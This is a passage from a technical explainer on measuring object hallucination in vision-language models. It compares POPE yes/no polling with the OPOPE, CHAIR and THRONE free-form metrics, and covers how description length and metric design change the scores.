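The clearest comparison uses the same kind of object list for both forms. Offline POPE (OPOPE), which came out in 2024 with a method called HALC, asks the model for a detailed description and then looks for POPE's objects in it. A mention counts as "yes" and silence as "no". Yang and colleagues ran both versions on three models without any hallucination method. Their published scores, averaged over the three splits, imply approximately these rates:

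| Model | Present objects, confirmed when asked | Present objects, mentioned | Absent objects, confirmed when asked | Absent objects, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89% | 64% | 22% | 6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 89% | 61% | 35% | 8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 97% | 45% | 80% | 3% |

MiniGPT-4 was the worst of the three models at rejecting absent objects when asked about them, because it accepted almost anything a question suggested. But it seldom mentioned absent objects in its own descriptions, and it mentioned fewer of them than the other two models did.

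When LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe an image, they behave as if they were answering the same yes/no questions with a much stricter threshold for saying yes. The implied d′ for LLaVA-1.5 is about 2.0 from yes/no answers and 1.9 from descriptions, and for mPLUG-Owl2 it is about 1.6 and 1.7. For MiniGPT-4 it is about 1.1 and 1.8, so the yes/no answers seem to understate what the model could recognise. These figures are rough because they come from averages, and because a model may omit an object for reasons other than failing to see it, such as treating it as unimportant or ending the description too soon.

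OPOPE is also a poor measure of missed objects, because a model can recognize an object without mentioning it. Its main score is therefore an F-score that gives very little weight to recall, with a beta of 0.2 compared with THRONE's 0.5.

### Errors in long descriptions

Descriptions can contain errors that separate questions would not produce, because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. In an example from Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a painting of a dog dressed like the Mona Lisa. It wrongly wrote that the dog was sitting in a chair, then added a dining table, a second chair and a bowl. POPE normally asks each question separately, so one wrong answer can't lead to another.

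Xing and colleagues measured the effect of length on a LLaVA model by limiting its descriptions to 64 or 512 tokens. With greedy decoding and the same prompt, the shorter description is just the beginning of the longer one:

| Limit | Average words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Present objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 54.9 | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% |
| 512 tokens | 97.2 | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% |

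For every 100 labelled objects, the first part mentions 66.3 of them and, at a CHAIRi of 6.2%, about 4.4 false ones. The full description mentions 80.3 real objects and about 11.9 false ones. The later part therefore adds 14.0 real objects and 7.5 false ones, so about a third of the objects that first appear there are hallucinations. (This treats each object as if the model mentioned it only once.)

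Earlier mistakes are only one possible cause of the increase. Another is that a model usually describes the most obvious objects first, leaving small and uncertain ones for the end. Xing and colleagues blame the growing distance between the image tokens and the text, since the usual way of encoding positions weakens the connection between distant tokens. When they trained a model with the image tokens arranged to reduce this distance, CHAIRs fell to 18.2% for the short descriptions and 43.0% for the long ones, but the gap between them remained almost as large as before. This distance therefore seems to explain little of the increase.

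Short captions avoid much of this risk, which complicates the comparison between InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 in the POPE paper:

| Instruction | Model | Average words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Generate a short caption of the image" | InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| "Generate a short caption of the image" | MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| "Provide a brief description of the given image" | InstructBLIP | 7.5 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
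| "Provide a brief description of the given image" | MiniGPT-4 | 116.2 | 31.5% | 9.2% |

If InstructBLIP had written captions as long as MiniGPT-4's while keeping its own error rate per word, about 10% of them would have contained a hallucination under the first instruction and 41% under the second. The first figure is slightly worse than MiniGPT-4's, and the second is clearly worse. InstructBLIP still has the lower CHAIRi, but that comparison isn't fair either, because an eight-word caption has room only for the most obvious objects.

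A method can also lower its hallucination score by making the model mention fewer of the objects in an image. At a stricter setting than the one in the methods table, REVERSE reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 50.0% to 13.6%, but coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 26.9%. At the setting in the table, hallucinations fell while coverage rose slightly, to 52.2%, which is much better evidence of an improvement.

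Longer responses do not always contain a higher share of false objects. In Xing and colleagues' test, LLaVA-RLHF, a version tuned on human preferences, wrote 118 words on average, 21 more than the ordinary model, but had a lower share of false objects (CHAIRi), at 10.5%.

### Errors in the free-form metrics

When a poll and a free-form metric disagree, the free-form metric may be the one that is wrong. CHAIR matches words against a list that treats "seat" as a synonym for "chair", so it counts a "toilet seat" as a chair. Kaul and colleagues checked CHAIR and THRONE against human judgements on 165 descriptions and estimated that 8.8% of CHAIR's verdicts were wrong, compared with 4.3% of THRONE's. Most of THRONE's mistakes came from class definitions. For example, MSCOCO counts a computer monitor as a television, but a language model usually doesn't.

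Free-form metrics can also rank models differently. MiniGPT-4 had the highest precision of the three models on OPOPE but the worst CHAIR scores, with hallucinations in 32.4% of its captions, compared with 20.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and 22.9% for mPLUG-Owl2. CHAIR counts every false object from the 80 classes, while OPOPE checks for only three absent objects per image in each split. The length limits also differed, at 64 tokens for CHAIR and 256 for OPOPE.

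Neither these metrics nor POPE can detect an invented object outside their lists of classes, and errors in the image labels affect them all. Still, a false object in a description is usually a real hallucination. Of 71 wrongly asserted objects that Kaul and colleagues examined in descriptions, only two were plausible confusions with a similar-looking object.

Some recent papers replace the word list with a commercial language model and still call the test POPE. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether POPE's objects appear in a detailed caption. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) uses GPT-4o to answer POPE's questions from the caption alone. These scores depend on the language model and on how much the caption covers, so they aren't comparable with ordinary POPE scores.

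According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE together. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026), which proposes another method for reducing hallucination, reports both and adds recall to its CHAIR results. Readers can use recall and average length to tell whether a model's descriptions became more accurate or just included less. For a yes/no poll, the false-yes rate allows the same kind of check, which F1 does not.
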